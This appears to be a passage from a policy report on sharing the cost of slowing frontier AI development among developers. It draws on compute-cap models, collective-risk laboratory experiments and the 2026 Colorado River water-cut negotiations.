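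The case for binding everyone looks fairly robust to these choices, since it assumes only that the first developer to arrive wins a prize and that everyone shares the danger. The model is less useful for deciding who should give up more, because its developers have equal fleets and equal prospects, and its common rule gives them all the same research share. It has no counterpart to L's larger fleet or S's thinner customer base.

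### How much time a compute cap buys

Larsen and Dean's rough estimate was that a 15% cap from January 2027 would buy about a year. The capability equation in Gan's papers offers a rough check. It makes research speed proportional to the square root of research compute, so a developer that cuts its research share from 50% to 15% initially works at about 55% of its former speed. The fleet doubles every six months, which partly makes up for the cut. If an uncapped developer would finish in 18 months, one with research share *x* finishes in

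12 × log₂[1 + √(0.5/*x*) × (2^1.5 − 1)] months.

For *x* = 0.15, the answer is 25.4 months, a delay of just over seven months. With the 64% research share in Larsen and Dean's example instead of 50%, the delay is about nine months. A delay of a full year would require a cap of 7.7%, as in the table above.

This doesn't refute Larsen and Dean's estimate, because they start counting in January 2027, whatever AI can do by then, while Gan starts when AI can automate coding. The check shows how much the result depends on new chips. If the fleet never grew, the 15% cap would add almost 15 months. If the fleet doubles every six months, the capped developer is back to its pre-cap level of research compute after ten and a half months. A limit on research's share of compute allows more research compute as the fleet grows, unlike a limit on chip-hours.

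Better algorithms can also replace compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he estimated the total computation used to develop it and the capacity of the hardware involved. He then asked which improvements researchers could still have developed under various compute caps.

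About half of the algorithmic innovations Barnett studied would still have been possible under very strict compute caps, such as limiting total computation to the amount used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, or limiting hardware to eight H100 chips. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His caps apply to each innovation separately, while Larsen and Dean's cap applies to everything a developer does. A 15% share of a frontier fleet is far more than eight chips, so their cap would mostly limit how many experiments a company can run at once. S, with 30 units left, could still pursue many of the same ideas as L, with 150, but fewer at a time.

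Half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress, since a few that required a lot of compute may have mattered most. Barnett also found that the compute used for the more demanding innovations doubled each year. If that continues, a fixed cap will block more of them over time. His conclusion would reverse if researchers could find ideas with little compute but confirm them only at large scale, because a cap would then prevent them from confirming what they found in small experiments.

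### Dividing compute inside one developer

Two of Gan's papers study a single developer without rivals. They are relevant to how much a company loses under a restriction, since it loses less if it reallocates its compute well. They can't show how to divide a cut among several companies. Both also use the racing paper's calibration, so agreement among the three papers isn't independent evidence.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares taking safety compute from customers with taking it from capability research. A regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no stage of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

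If customers supply all the extra compute at a constant rate, safety research rises from 5% to 14.8% of the total, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 58%. Gan finds that a plan that starts with more than a third of compute in safety and declines to 5% by the halfway point in capability lowers the chance further, to 51%, because early safety findings protect all later development. Customers also give up less when the models are still weak and the fleet is small, and every new model still arrives on schedule.

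Which use of compute to cut again depends on how much compute customers can use once the frontier work is finished. If all the research chips can switch to serving customers, the best constant plan does not cut capability research. If none can, the plan cuts research from 50% to 40.7% of compute, keeps customers' share at 45%, and lowers the risk to about 55%.

Changing how the model values services can also reverse the answer. In the model, each extra unit of compute benefits customers less than the last. When Gan makes those benefits shrink faster, research should give up compute even if every freed chip can serve customers. The burden also shifts towards research when customers give up more, because their remaining compute becomes more valuable. With full switching, this happens once the permitted loss of services passes about 30%.

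Uncertainty about how well safety research works hardly changes the preferred plan, except when safety work also advances capability. In that case, the plan's catastrophe risk at the 11.5% limit can be up to 5.9 percentage points above the lowest achievable. The relabelling problem that troubles auditors can therefore increase catastrophe risk even when the developer is honest.

The companion paper, Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares pauses, compute floors, lag rules and risk ceilings. It examines whether a regulator can promise to limit both monthly danger and delay without knowing how productive safety research is. It models a rival only as a 12-month deadline, based on the AI Futures Project's guess that a competitor would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped.

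The risk ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Just running the final model without any safety knowledge would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the assumed productivity, and the whole reduction takes 17.2 months. The developer has 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 more. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, no plan could meet both the ceiling and the 30-month deadline.

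That minimum leaves no compute for development. Gan therefore tests a plan that can reach the end. The developer does only safety research for a year, then repeats its original development path. By then its fleet has quadrupled, so the same research takes an eighth of its compute instead of half. The plan works if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed value, and at that level it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe.

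Customers, however, get nothing for 30 months. Gan counts this as a loss of only 13% of services over five years, because growing fleets make the later years far more valuable. A company with competitors would lose more, because its customers would leave in the first month and might not return. If the regulator can be sure that productivity is at least as high as assumed, a shorter version needs only seven and a half months of pure safety research and loses about 4% of five-year services.

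The paper then compares rules under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research might work. Each set starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe if development proceeds at full speed, and each rule may delay development by a year.

| Rule | Least favourable version | Most favourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | 15 points lower | 71 points lower |
| Pause, with freed compute going to safety research | 21 points lower | 68 points lower |
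| Lag on models used for research | 12 points higher | 36 points lower |
| Risk ceiling | 24 points higher | 74 points lower |

Rules that move compute into safety early do well in all ten versions. A lag rule delays development mostly near the end, when the models in use are already dangerous and little time remains for new knowledge to help.

Even the better results reverse if safety research produces nothing. In that case, compute floors raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 points and the lag rule raises it by 16.8, because the developer spends longer with each dangerous model. A one-year pause at the start would still lower the risk by 4.7 points, because the fleet keeps growing during the pause and the developer later passes through the most dangerous stages faster. That benefit disappears if faster jumps in capability are disproportionately dangerous, which is why others fear a pause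 that lets unused compute accumulate.

The best time to pause can change too. At the assumed productivity, a year spent on safety at the start, followed by the original development path, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. If safety research instead triples in productivity as models improve, and half of what researchers learn early no longer applies to later models, the best time to start moves to the tenth month and the risk falls only to 27%.

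Floors, pauses and lags fix the delay in advance but leave the remaining danger uncertain. A ceiling fixes the danger, so the delay depends on how productive safety research is. Meeting Gan's ceiling takes 12 months at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 at a quarter. The paper models only one developer, but if there were two and S's safety research were half as productive as L's, a ceiling would delay S by 25 months and L by 12. Identical floors would delay both by a year and leave S's model more dangerous than L's.

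## Laboratory experiments on sharing a joint cost

In race models, developers work out which option benefits them most and choose it. Experimenters have observed how people behave in a similar position, though the participants are usually students playing for a few tens of euros. In the best-known design, a group must raise a fixed sum together, or everyone risks losing whatever money they have left.

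### Paying together to avoid a loss

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept the rest of their money. Otherwise, they lost the rest with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the treatment. Players knew this probability from the start.

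An equal share of the target is €20, which leaves each player with €20. If nobody pays, each player keeps €40 × (1 − *p*) on average, where *p* is the chance of losing the money. That is €4 at 90%, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Reaching the target is clearly worthwhile only at 90%.

When the risk of loss was 90%, only five of the ten groups reached the target, compared with one of ten at 50% and none at 10%. Players in the groups that failed at 90% would have been five times better off if everyone had paid an equal share. But each of them would rather pay €16 than €20 if somebody else makes up the difference, and a group in which several people think this way ends up short. Developers could likewise agree that a danger is serious and that slowing down is worth the cost, and still not slow down enough.

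### Unequal players and pledges

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues repeated the game with 240 students and a 50% chance of loss. A computer set everyone's payments for the first three rounds. In the equal treatments, each player paid €2 a round. In the unequal ones, three players paid €4 a round and the other three paid nothing, so when players began choosing their own payments, the "poor" had €28 and the "rich" had €40. In half the treatments, players also announced twice how much they intended to pay, but the announcements weren't binding.

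| Groups that reached the target | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Each treatment had only ten groups. If inequality had no effect, chance would still produce a gap as large as five against two about one time in six. The evidence that pledges help unequal players is somewhat stronger, since chance would produce a gap as large as the one observed about one time in twelve.

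Inequality changes who gains from success. If everyone pays €2 in each remaining round, the rich finish with €26 and the poor with €14. If nobody pays, they finish with €20 and €14 on average. The poor gain nothing from splitting the remaining cost equally, so they have a reason to take part only if the rich pay more. In the successful groups, the rich did pay more in the remaining rounds, and both types paid about €20 each over the whole game. In the failing groups, the rich paid €12.83 each and the poor €18.17.

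A poor player in this game resembles a developer that cut back before the agreement began. The successful groups in effect gave credit for earlier payments, whereas a proportional cut from current use penalises earlier cutbacks, as it did when S lost eight units for slowing down early. The comparison is loose because the rich players had both more money and smaller past contributions, and the experiment can't show which difference the players were correcting.

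Groups don't always correct the imbalance. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a version in which the six players received between €20 and €60 at random. Poorer players carried a disproportionate share of the cost in that experiment and in *When Fairness Is Not Enough*. A small developer might do the same to save an agreement it badly needs.

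Players' views of fairness varied with their wealth in the game. After Tavoni's game, 90% of the poor players but only 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should pay more. In the first round in which players could choose their contributions, rich players paid an average of €3.17 in groups that went on to succeed and €2.06 in groups that failed. Early contributions from the rich may persuade others to contribute, or some groups may have contained more generous people.

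Players also largely kept their pledges. For the last three rounds, unequal groups pledged an average of €32.60 in total and paid €31.80. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that communication helped cooperative players persevere when their group fell behind, but did not sway genuine free riders.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

In all these games, the players knew that €120 would make them safe. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, made the threshold uncertain in some treatments. Players in groups of ten contributed chips instead of euros. Each contributed chip paid every player 5 cents, and missing the threshold cost every player €15. In one treatment, the threshold was 150 chips. In another, it could be anywhere between 100 and 200, and the players learned the number only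 after contributing. In two further treatments, the size of the loss was uncertain, and the threshold was known in one but not the other.

When players knew the threshold, most groups contributed enough to reach it, even if they didn't know how large the loss would be. When they didn't know the threshold, most groups contributed fewer than 100 chips, which made the loss certain.

The incentives explain the difference. A player's first chips were cheap, but the ones needed to reach safety cost €1 each. If the threshold is known to be 150 and exactly 150 chips would be contributed, a player who withholds one saves €1 but loses €15.05. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, withholding one chip raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That adds 15 cents to the player's expected loss, and the player also forgoes the 5 cents the chip would have paid, so keeping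 it gains the player 80 cents on average.

In general, if the possible thresholds cover a range of *w* chips and missing the threshold costs *D* euros, a player has a selfish reason to pay for the last chip only if

*D*/*w* + 0.05 > 1.

With a loss of €15, the range has to be narrower than about 16 chips, or roughly 142 to 158. Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* tested this kind of dividing line and found that behaviour changed sharply around it.

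Research that narrows the range of possible thresholds should therefore help, but it may have to narrow it a lot. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes an experiment with 240 people in groups of six. Each person started with $40 and could lose 90% of whatever they had left. Cooperation improved, though not reliably, when a warning placed the threshold to within 10%, but it did not improve when the warning was only accurate to within 30%.

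These results seem bad for pacing, because no AI evaluator can place a danger threshold to within 10%. But the collapse depends on the size of the loss as well as the width of the range. If missing the threshold had cost each player €100 instead of €15, the expected loss from withholding a chip would have been €1.05, and paying would have made sense even with the full range of 100 to 200. Paying may likewise make sense for a developer that expects a catastrophe to destroy its whole business, but not for one that expects only a bad quarter.

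The players also shared the same uncertainty about the threshold, since everyone had read the same instructions, and none of these experiments tested players who held different beliefs about it. Developers do disagree about the threshold. Suppose one is sure that the industry can safely use 180 units of compute for capability research, and another is sure that the limit is 400. They will not agree to cut use below 400 units, even though neither is uncertain. Evidence would have to bring their estimates together, and making each developer more confident in its own estimate could do harm.

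There may be no threshold for danger from AI. In Gan's models, danger builds up gradually as developers work with more capable systems, so each extra month of restraint removes a little risk, much as each chip did in the treatment where cooperation collapsed. A legislature could partly address this by setting its own threshold, such as a capability checkpoint, with a large penalty for crossing it. This would work only if developers believed the penalty would be imposed.

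### One number or many

Climate negotiators have tried letting each country choose its own pledge and tailoring a target to each country. *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) compares both methods with a third, in which everyone negotiates over a single number.

The 500 participants played in groups of four. In the main treatments, the four players had different endowments (200, 120, 100 and 80 points) and benefited differently from a joint project. Each point invested returned between 0.4 and 0.8 points to the investor but up to 2.2 to the group, so each player did best by investing nothing while the others invested. The players could negotiate for three minutes before investing.

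Under separate commitments, each player decided only their own investment. Under a tailored package, all the negotiators had to agree on a list of individual amounts. Under the uniform rule, each player proposed a minimum for everyone, and the lowest proposal applied to all. Schmidt and Ockenfels ran each method once with enforced commitments and once with commitments that anyone could break without penalty. The percentages below are shares of the investment that would have been best for the group.

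| Method | Committed, enforced | Invested, enforced | Committed, not enforced | Invested, not enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate commitments | 40% | 45% | 65% | 34% |
| Tailored package | 33% | 48% | 25% | 34% |
| Uniform minimum | 73% | 83% | 78% | 52% |

The uniform rule protects players who propose a high minimum, because they never have to invest more than the others in the deal. A low proposal reduces the minimum for everyone, including the people whose investments benefit the proposer. The tailored package failed for a different reason. With enforcement, only 43% of those negotiations ended in agreement, though negotiators who did agree committed to 87% of the best level.

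In a control experiment with four identical players, the uniform rule no longer had an advantage over the package. Investment was 57% under the rule and 58% under the package. The rule's single number apparently helps unequal parties because they have no obvious way to divide a cost. Frontier developers are very unequal, so the main treatments are the better guide.

Under the uniform rule, all players had to meet the same minimum number of points. Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest that a uniform proportional rule may suit other problems. Their result therefore favours negotiating over a single figure, but does not show whether it should be a flat ceiling, a percentage cut or a share of each fleet. Larsen and Dean's 15% cap is such a figure. A tailored package would give each company a different allowance, adjusted for its size, safety record and customers.

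The lowest-proposal rule also lets the least willing party weaken the restriction for everyone. If L proposes to limit capability research to 15% of each fleet and S proposes 40%, the limit is 40%. L can then use 400 units for capability research and S can use 80, for a total of 480 instead of the 180 allowed under L's proposal. Schmidt and Ockenfels see the same danger among 192 countries and prefer to start with a club of willing major players.

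In the unenforced columns, players who set their own commitments promised 65% and delivered 34%, a less encouraging result than in Tavoni's game. Tavoni's players had a reason to keep their pledges, since one missing payment could make the whole group miss the target, and they could see in each round who had paid. In this game, players always earned more by breaking a promise. How well developers keep voluntary pacing pledges probably depends on which of these two situations they think they are in.

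### Bargaining over claims

Gächter and Riedl (2005), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, had pairs bargain over a sum of money. The better performer in a quiz earned a claim to the larger share, but the sum then turned out to be too small to cover both claims. A pair that couldn't agree got nothing, so the quiz winner had no more power than the loser. Although the claims no longer held, they still affected the opening offers, the concessions, how long the pair bargained and whether it reached a deal.

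In a companion paper, *Dividing Justly in Bargaining Problems with Claims* (2006), Gächter and Riedl compared these deals with the formal division rules. People with no stake judged proportional division the fairest, but the pairs' own deals were closest to equal awards. If L and S were dividing 180 units according to past research, impartial judges would lean towards 144 and 36, while bargaining would move the result towards 90 each.

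That pull would probably be weaker between real companies. In the laboratory, both sides lost everything if they failed to agree. Without a deal, L goes back to 640 units of capability research and S to 160, so L has less to fear from a breakdown. The experiment's more durable lesson is that a baseline is hard to bargain away once a company regards it as earned, even when nobody has a legal right to it.

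### People playing an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied what people do without any agreement. Their 338 participants raced in pairs. In each round, safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Unsafe development also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Each race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

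Neither raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% nor people's attitude to risk made a significant difference to how often they chose unsafe development. But the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's unsafe move. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead, although this effect was only just significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned either comparison in advance, so both need repeating.

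The players could not negotiate or pay each other, so the experiment provides only limited evidence about sharing a cost. It still suggests a risk in dividing the cost in a way that puts the laggard further behind, as the 15% cap does by widening L's advantage in research compute from 4:1 to 5:1. S might cheat because it is falling behind, and L might cheat too once it noticed.

### From students to companies

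The groups in these experiments are about as small as the group of frontier developers, which makes the results more relevant. But one holdout matters more among three parties than among six. If one of the six players in Milinski's game pays nothing, the other five can still reach the target by paying €24 each. In a group of three with the same target per head, the other two would each have to pay €30 of their €40.

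The games differ more from AI development in what participants know. The players in Milinski's and Tavoni's games knew the rules and the chance of loss, and Tavoni's could see every payment after each round. Developers can't see each other's compute logs, and a rival may cut back less than it claims. The success rates in the games are therefore a better guide to an agreement with working audits than to one without them.

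The stakes in these experiments are tiny compared with those AI developers face. Schmidt and Ockenfels paid participants an average of €19.91 for about 90 minutes. People may be more generous with €20 than a company is with a year's revenue, or more careless about a simulated disaster than a real one. These differences would bias estimates of what companies would contribute in opposite directions.

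Most players also answered only to themselves, while a chief executive answers to a board and shareholders. An experiment with elected representatives comes closer to the executive's position. *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015) outlines a version in which 18 players formed six "countries" of three. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), the members of each country could vote their representative out between games. Voters tended to choose selfish representatives, who held back until fairer players made up the shortfall. The groups still did well, but the countries with the toughest representatives did best. Shareholders might reward an executive for the same tactic, but it would fail if every company had such an executive.

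Outsiders in these games are less of a threat than a rival developer could be. Schmidt and Ockenfels let players stay out of the negotiations and still benefit from what the others invested. With enforced commitments, between 12% and 18% did so, depending on the method. These players could avoid paying, but they couldn't undo what the others had paid for, as a rival developer might by building a dangerous system itself. Suppose an outsider could make a group's payments useless with probability *r*, leaving everyone exposed to the original danger. With a 90% danger, a player in Milinski's game who paid an equal share would keep 20 × (1 − 0.9*r*) euros on average, against €4 for paying nothing, so paying would be worthwhile unless *r* exceeded 89%. With a 60% danger, the limit falls to 33%. Developers who think the danger is moderate therefore have much more reason to worry about an outsider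 than those who think disaster is nearly certain, even before counting the customers either group might lose.

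## Field evidence from the Colorado River

Unlike students in an experiment, who divide money they received an hour earlier, cities and farm districts along the Colorado River have planned for decades around water they are legally entitled to. The river serves about 40 million people in seven US states, as well as users in Mexico. Since 2007 there has been a written schedule of cuts for dry years. By 2026 the shortage was too severe for that schedule, and the states had to negotiate a new one while the two main reservoirs were at record lows.

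### Senior rights and a late canal

The Colorado River Compact of 1922 allots 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year (an acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons) to the Upper Basin states of Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming, and the same amount to the Lower Basin states of Arizona, California and Nevada. According to the federal Bureau of Reclamation's page *Boulder Canyon Operations Office*, Congress then divided the lower share into 4.4 million acre-feet for California, 2.8 million for Arizona and 300,000 for Nevada. A 1944 treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 million.

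These promises add up to 16.5 million acre-feet. The Fence Post's *Feds plot new plan for the Colorado River's next 10 years* reports that the Compact assumed an average inflow of 18 million. The river has carried far less than that since a long drought began in 2000.

Western water law mostly applies the priority rule to determine who loses water first in a shortage, since state shares don't settle this. The senior right belongs to whoever first put the water to use.

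The Central Arizona Project, a 336-mile canal that carries river water to Phoenix and Tucson, is Arizona's largest user of the river. Congress had to authorise it, and California's representatives had the votes to stop it. They let the bill pass in 1968, after it ranked the canal's users behind California's claim to 4.4 million acre-feet. Farms near Yuma and other older Arizona users kept their earlier rank, so Arizona's cuts fall almost entirely on the canal.

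California ranks its own users of the river under a 1931 agreement. Farm districts hold the first 3.85 million acre-feet, and the Metropolitan Water District, which supplies about 19 million people around Los Angeles and San Diego, holds the next 550,000. Metropolitan gets more by buying or trading for farm water, but only when a farm district agrees. The most powerful farm district is the Imperial Irrigation District, which uses more Colorado River water than any other entity in the West.

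Courts enforce these rankings, though slowly. Arizona sued California in 1953, and the final settlements and consolidated decree in the Supreme Court's *Arizona v. California* came in 2006.

### A schedule tied to a lake level

In 2007, the states and the US Interior Department agreed on guidelines that linked cuts to the surface level of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam. Each August, Reclamation projected the level for the following 1 January, and that projection set the next year's cut. A 2019 drought plan added further cuts. The table gives both sets of cuts in thousands of acre-feet a year.

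| Lake Mead level (feet above sea level) | Arizona, 2007 only | Nevada, 2007 only | Arizona, both | Nevada, both | California, both | Total, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,090 to 1,075 | 0 | 0 | 192 | 8 | 0 | 200 |
| 1,075 to 1,050 | 320 | 13 | 512 | 21 | 0 | 533 |
| 1,050 to 1,045 | 400 | 17 | 592 | 25 | 0 | 617 |
| 1,045 to 1,040 | 400 | 17 | 640 | 27 | 200 | 867 |
| 1,040 to 1,035 | 400 | 17 | 640 | 27 | 250 | 917 |
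| 1,035 to 1,030 | 400 | 17 | 640 | 27 | 300 | 967 |
| 1,030 to 1,025 | 400 | 17 | 640 | 27 | 350 | 1,017 |
| Below 1,025 | 480 | 20 | 720 | 30 | 350 | 1,100 |

In 2017, Mexico accepted its own extra steps of 41,000 to 150,000 acre-feet a year over the same range of lake levels (Central Arizona Project, 2017).

California gave up nothing in 2007, and in the 2019 drought plan it agreed to contribute only once Lake Mead had fallen below 1,045 feet. Its legal rank didn't require it to contribute at all, but the Metropolitan Water District had its own water at risk. Since 2007, a programme called Intentionally Created Surplus has let users who save water leave it in the lake and take it out later. Metropolitan had nearly 600,000 acre-feet stored this way and warned that, without the drought plan, it could lose access to that water in a shortage (Metropolitan Water District, 2019).

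Imperial had less reason to hurry. Its board had approved the plan with conditions that probably couldn't be met before the March 2019 deadline. Metropolitan agreed to cover Imperial's share as well as its own, and the plan went ahead without Imperial.

The automatic triggers worked. In August 2021, the projection fell below 1,075 feet for the first time, and Arizona gave up 512,000 acre-feet in 2022 without anyone reopening the agreement. A lower projection raised its cut to 592,000 acre-feet for 2023. The states had negotiated these cuts years earlier, when nobody knew how soon each row of the table would apply.

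But the scheduled cuts were too small. In the summer of 2022, Reclamation asked for another 2 to 4 million acre-feet of savings, several times what the schedule required, and the states missed the deadline for agreeing on them. No automatic rule covered savings that large, since the schedule stopped at 1.1 million acre-feet.

### Paying senior users to save

Federal money ended that deadlock. In May 2023, the three Lower Basin states offered to save 3 million acre-feet of water by the end of 2026. LAist reported that the Interior Department would pay users for 2.3 million acre-feet and that the states would save the other 700,000 without compensation. Western Livestock Journal's *CO River Lower Basin states reach an agreement* put the possible payments at $1.2 billion, or about $520 per compensated acre-foot.

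The payments changed who saved water. The schedule required nothing from California at the time, but its users offered to save up to 1.6 million acre-feet, more than half of the total, according to a state press release, *California Water Users and U.S. Bureau of Reclamation Sign Historic Agreements*. Imperial offered an extra 250,000 acre-feet a year if it received federal funding. Holders of senior rights can still save water, but they can ask to be paid for it.

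As a second reward for saving water, users could store it and draw on it later. Under the terms proposed for 2027 and 2028, the government would deduct 10% when a user stores most kinds of saved water, then 3% of the balance each year for evaporation. A city that saves 100,000 acre-feet could therefore draw on 90,000 at first and 87,300 a year later. The Interior Department's *Record of Decision* (2026) states that one purpose of the programme is to assure savers that nobody else will claim their water.

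This assurance hasn't removed every reason to hide how much water could be saved. *To deal with Colorado River cuts, some Arizona utilities will get water* (2026), from the Phoenix radio station KJZZ, describes a plan in which Arizona utilities leave river water in Lake Mead and receive the same amount from an underground reserve. It reports that Arizona had hesitated to use the reserve because other states and the federal government might conclude that it could withstand bigger cuts. Developer S faced a similar problem when its early restraint lowered its baseline. The law protects Arizona's baseline, but the state fears a weaker position in the next negotiation.

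### The federal decision of August 2026

The 2007 guidelines and the 2019 plan were due to expire in 2026, and negotiators missed repeated deadlines for replacing them. The Interior Secretary convened the governors of all seven states several times, which the Interior Department calls a first in modern history, but the governors did not reach an agreement.

The states disagreed mainly over the baseline for measuring cuts. The Lower Basin states wanted mandatory cuts in all seven states. The Upper Basin states replied that poor snowfall already cuts their supply in dry years, because most of their users depend on streamflow rather than a large upstream reservoir. They have never used their full legal entitlement of 7.5 million acre-feet, so a cut measured from it would take little of the water they now use, while a cut from present use would penalise them for having developed more slowly.

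On 21 August, the Interior Department issued a ten-year framework and guidelines for the first two years. The framework allows cuts of up to 3.0 million acre-feet a year in the Lower Basin. *Operating Guidelines* (2026) sets the cut at 1.25 million acre-feet a year for 2027 and 2028, and the basin's three states are to save a further 700,000 acre-feet over 2026 to 2028 through voluntary agreements. Upstream, the framework provides only for voluntary contributions of up to 200,000 acre-feet a year. Mexico's reductions are separate. Hager (2026), in *U.S. and Mexico sign new Colorado River sharing deal*, reports that Mexico accepted less water in an agreement signed on 2 September.

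The Interior Department's cut of 1.25 million acre-feet a year applies whether or not the Lower Basin states agree on how to divide it. If they sign an agreement among themselves, Arizona loses 760,000 acre-feet a year, California 440,000 and Nevada 50,000. If they don't, the Secretary divides the cut according to existing law, and Arizona would almost certainly lose more. The 760,000 is Arizona's share under the deal, though news reports often present it as a cut the federal government imposed.

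How much more depends on how the Secretary reads the law. The first row below assumes that California's seniority protects it completely and, to keep the comparison simple, that Nevada still loses 50,000.

| Division of 1.25 million acre-feet | Arizona | California | Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's seniority in full | 1,200,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Three-state agreement | 760,000 | 440,000 | 50,000 |
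| Proportional to legal shares | 466,667 | 733,333 | 50,000 |

Under the agreement, California's cut would be 60% of its proportional share, and Nevada's cut of 50,000 would be exactly proportional. The division is also close to the last row of the old schedule, which cut Arizona by 720,000, California by 350,000 and Nevada by 30,000. The states seem to have started from those numbers, with California accepting 90,000 of the extra 150,000.

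These cuts look larger than they are because each is measured from a state's legal share, and all three states already use much less than that. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Forecast of End of Year Consumptive Use* (2026) gives the figures for 2025.

| State | Legal share | Use in 2025 | Limit under the agreement | Cut from legal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2,800,000 | 1,922,007 | 2,040,000 | 27% |
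| California | 4,400,000 | 3,655,411 | 3,960,000 | 10% |
| Nevada | 300,000 | 197,611 | 250,000 | 17% |
| Total | 7,500,000 | 5,775,029 | 6,250,000 | 17% |

The new limit is 475,000 acre-feet above what the three states used in 2025. It still imposes a burden, because the old schedule and government payments for saving water both helped keep use low that year. Much of the argument is therefore about who will keep saving when the payments stop. Arizona also has a lot to lose if the deal fails, because a cut of 1.2 million acre-feet would leave it with 1.6 million, about 320,000 less than it used in 2025.

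The new guidelines rely less on automatic triggers than the old ones. The cut stays at 1.25 million acre-feet as the lake falls, and if the projected level drops below 1,010 feet, the Secretary must consult the states about further action. Consultation lets the government respond to conditions nobody foresaw, but the states will argue about the next cut during an emergency, which they avoided under the 2007 schedule.

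### Lawsuits alongside the talks

Nevada sued the federal government on 24 August. In *Arizona joins lawsuit challenging Colorado River cuts*, Duhownik reports that the suit alleges violations of administrative law, environmental law and the Law of the River, the collective name for the compacts, statutes, contracts and court decrees that govern the Colorado. Nevada wants a judge to halt the plan and cancel it, along with the environmental study behind it. Nevada's share of the river is small, but the river supplies 90% of the water used in the Las Vegas Valley.

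Arizona joined the case in October. Governor Katie Hobbs argued that the government had failed to hold the Upper Basin to the deliveries it owes downstream. The upper states claim priority under the same body of law, and the Interior Department declined to settle the question. Its decision preserves each state's right to sue, even if that state cooperates with the plan, and sets no precedent for later guidelines. This makes it easier for a state to compromise for two years, because doing so doesn't permanently concede its legal argument.

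The suit still complicated the three-state deal. According to Wyoming Public Media's *New Colorado River rules start Oct. 1, but questions linger*, Arizona's chief negotiator, Tom Buschatzke, said it took time to work out how the case and the agreement would fit together. John Berggren of Western Resource Advocates, an environmental group, said people were waiting to see how the federal government responded. A party that might win a better share through litigation has a reason to delay signing while that option remains open.

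### California's promise and California's users

California could have relied on its senior water rights and offered nothing. KJZZ's *Arizona is waiting for answers about its water future with Colorado River* (2026) suggests three reasons it made an offer: parts of Southern California also get water from the Sierra Nevada, so they can spare some river water; California may want a favour from Arizona later; and water agencies value knowing their supply in advance.

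The designers of the agreement also gave a senior state something to lose by refusing to sign. The agreement would let users keep adding to their stored water through 2028 and withdraw it until 2038. Without it, most stored water would return to the older rules, and nobody could store more after December 2026. Metropolitan could use some of its stored water to soften its own cut, although the three states together could withdraw no more than 800,000 acre-feet between 2026 and 2028.

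But separate agencies use California's water, and the state's negotiators offered 440,000 acre-feet before settling which agencies would give them up. In KJZZ's *This Colorado River plan would ease Arizona water cutbacks*, Metropolitan's Colorado River manager, Bill Hasencamp, says his agency had expected to supply half and farm districts the rest. The farm districts didn't commit. "I think the board got ahead of its contractors, frankly," he said of the state's Colorado River Board.

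Metropolitan offered to pay the farm districts, but they hadn't accepted. They may have wanted a higher price. They may also have feared, as Arizona did with its underground reserve, that a voluntary cut would come to be expected. Imperial said it was open to being part of the solution and pointed to a separate plan that could save about 160,000 acre-feet in 2026, with or without the three-state deal.

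By 2 December, Buschatzke was saying that Imperial wasn't part of the agreement. KJZZ's *Arizona moves toward finalizing Colorado River agreement, but uncertainty in California remains* reports that the states had nevertheless sent the federal government a draft containing the full 440,000, and that Metropolitan would probably have to supply much or all of it. Supplying all of it would take twice what Metropolitan had planned and four-fifths of its basic right of 550,000. Metropolitan's board hadn't approved such a cut. Arizona's Legislature, the only one in the seven states with a vote on such deals, hadn't approved the agreement either.

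The new limits take effect on 1 January 2027, but even that deadline is flexible. Buschatzke thought the states could finish the paperwork afterwards if everyone had agreed in principle by then, and Hasencamp saw no harm in signing in mid-January. This allows a little more time to complete a deal, but it also takes some pressure off the agencies that are holding out.

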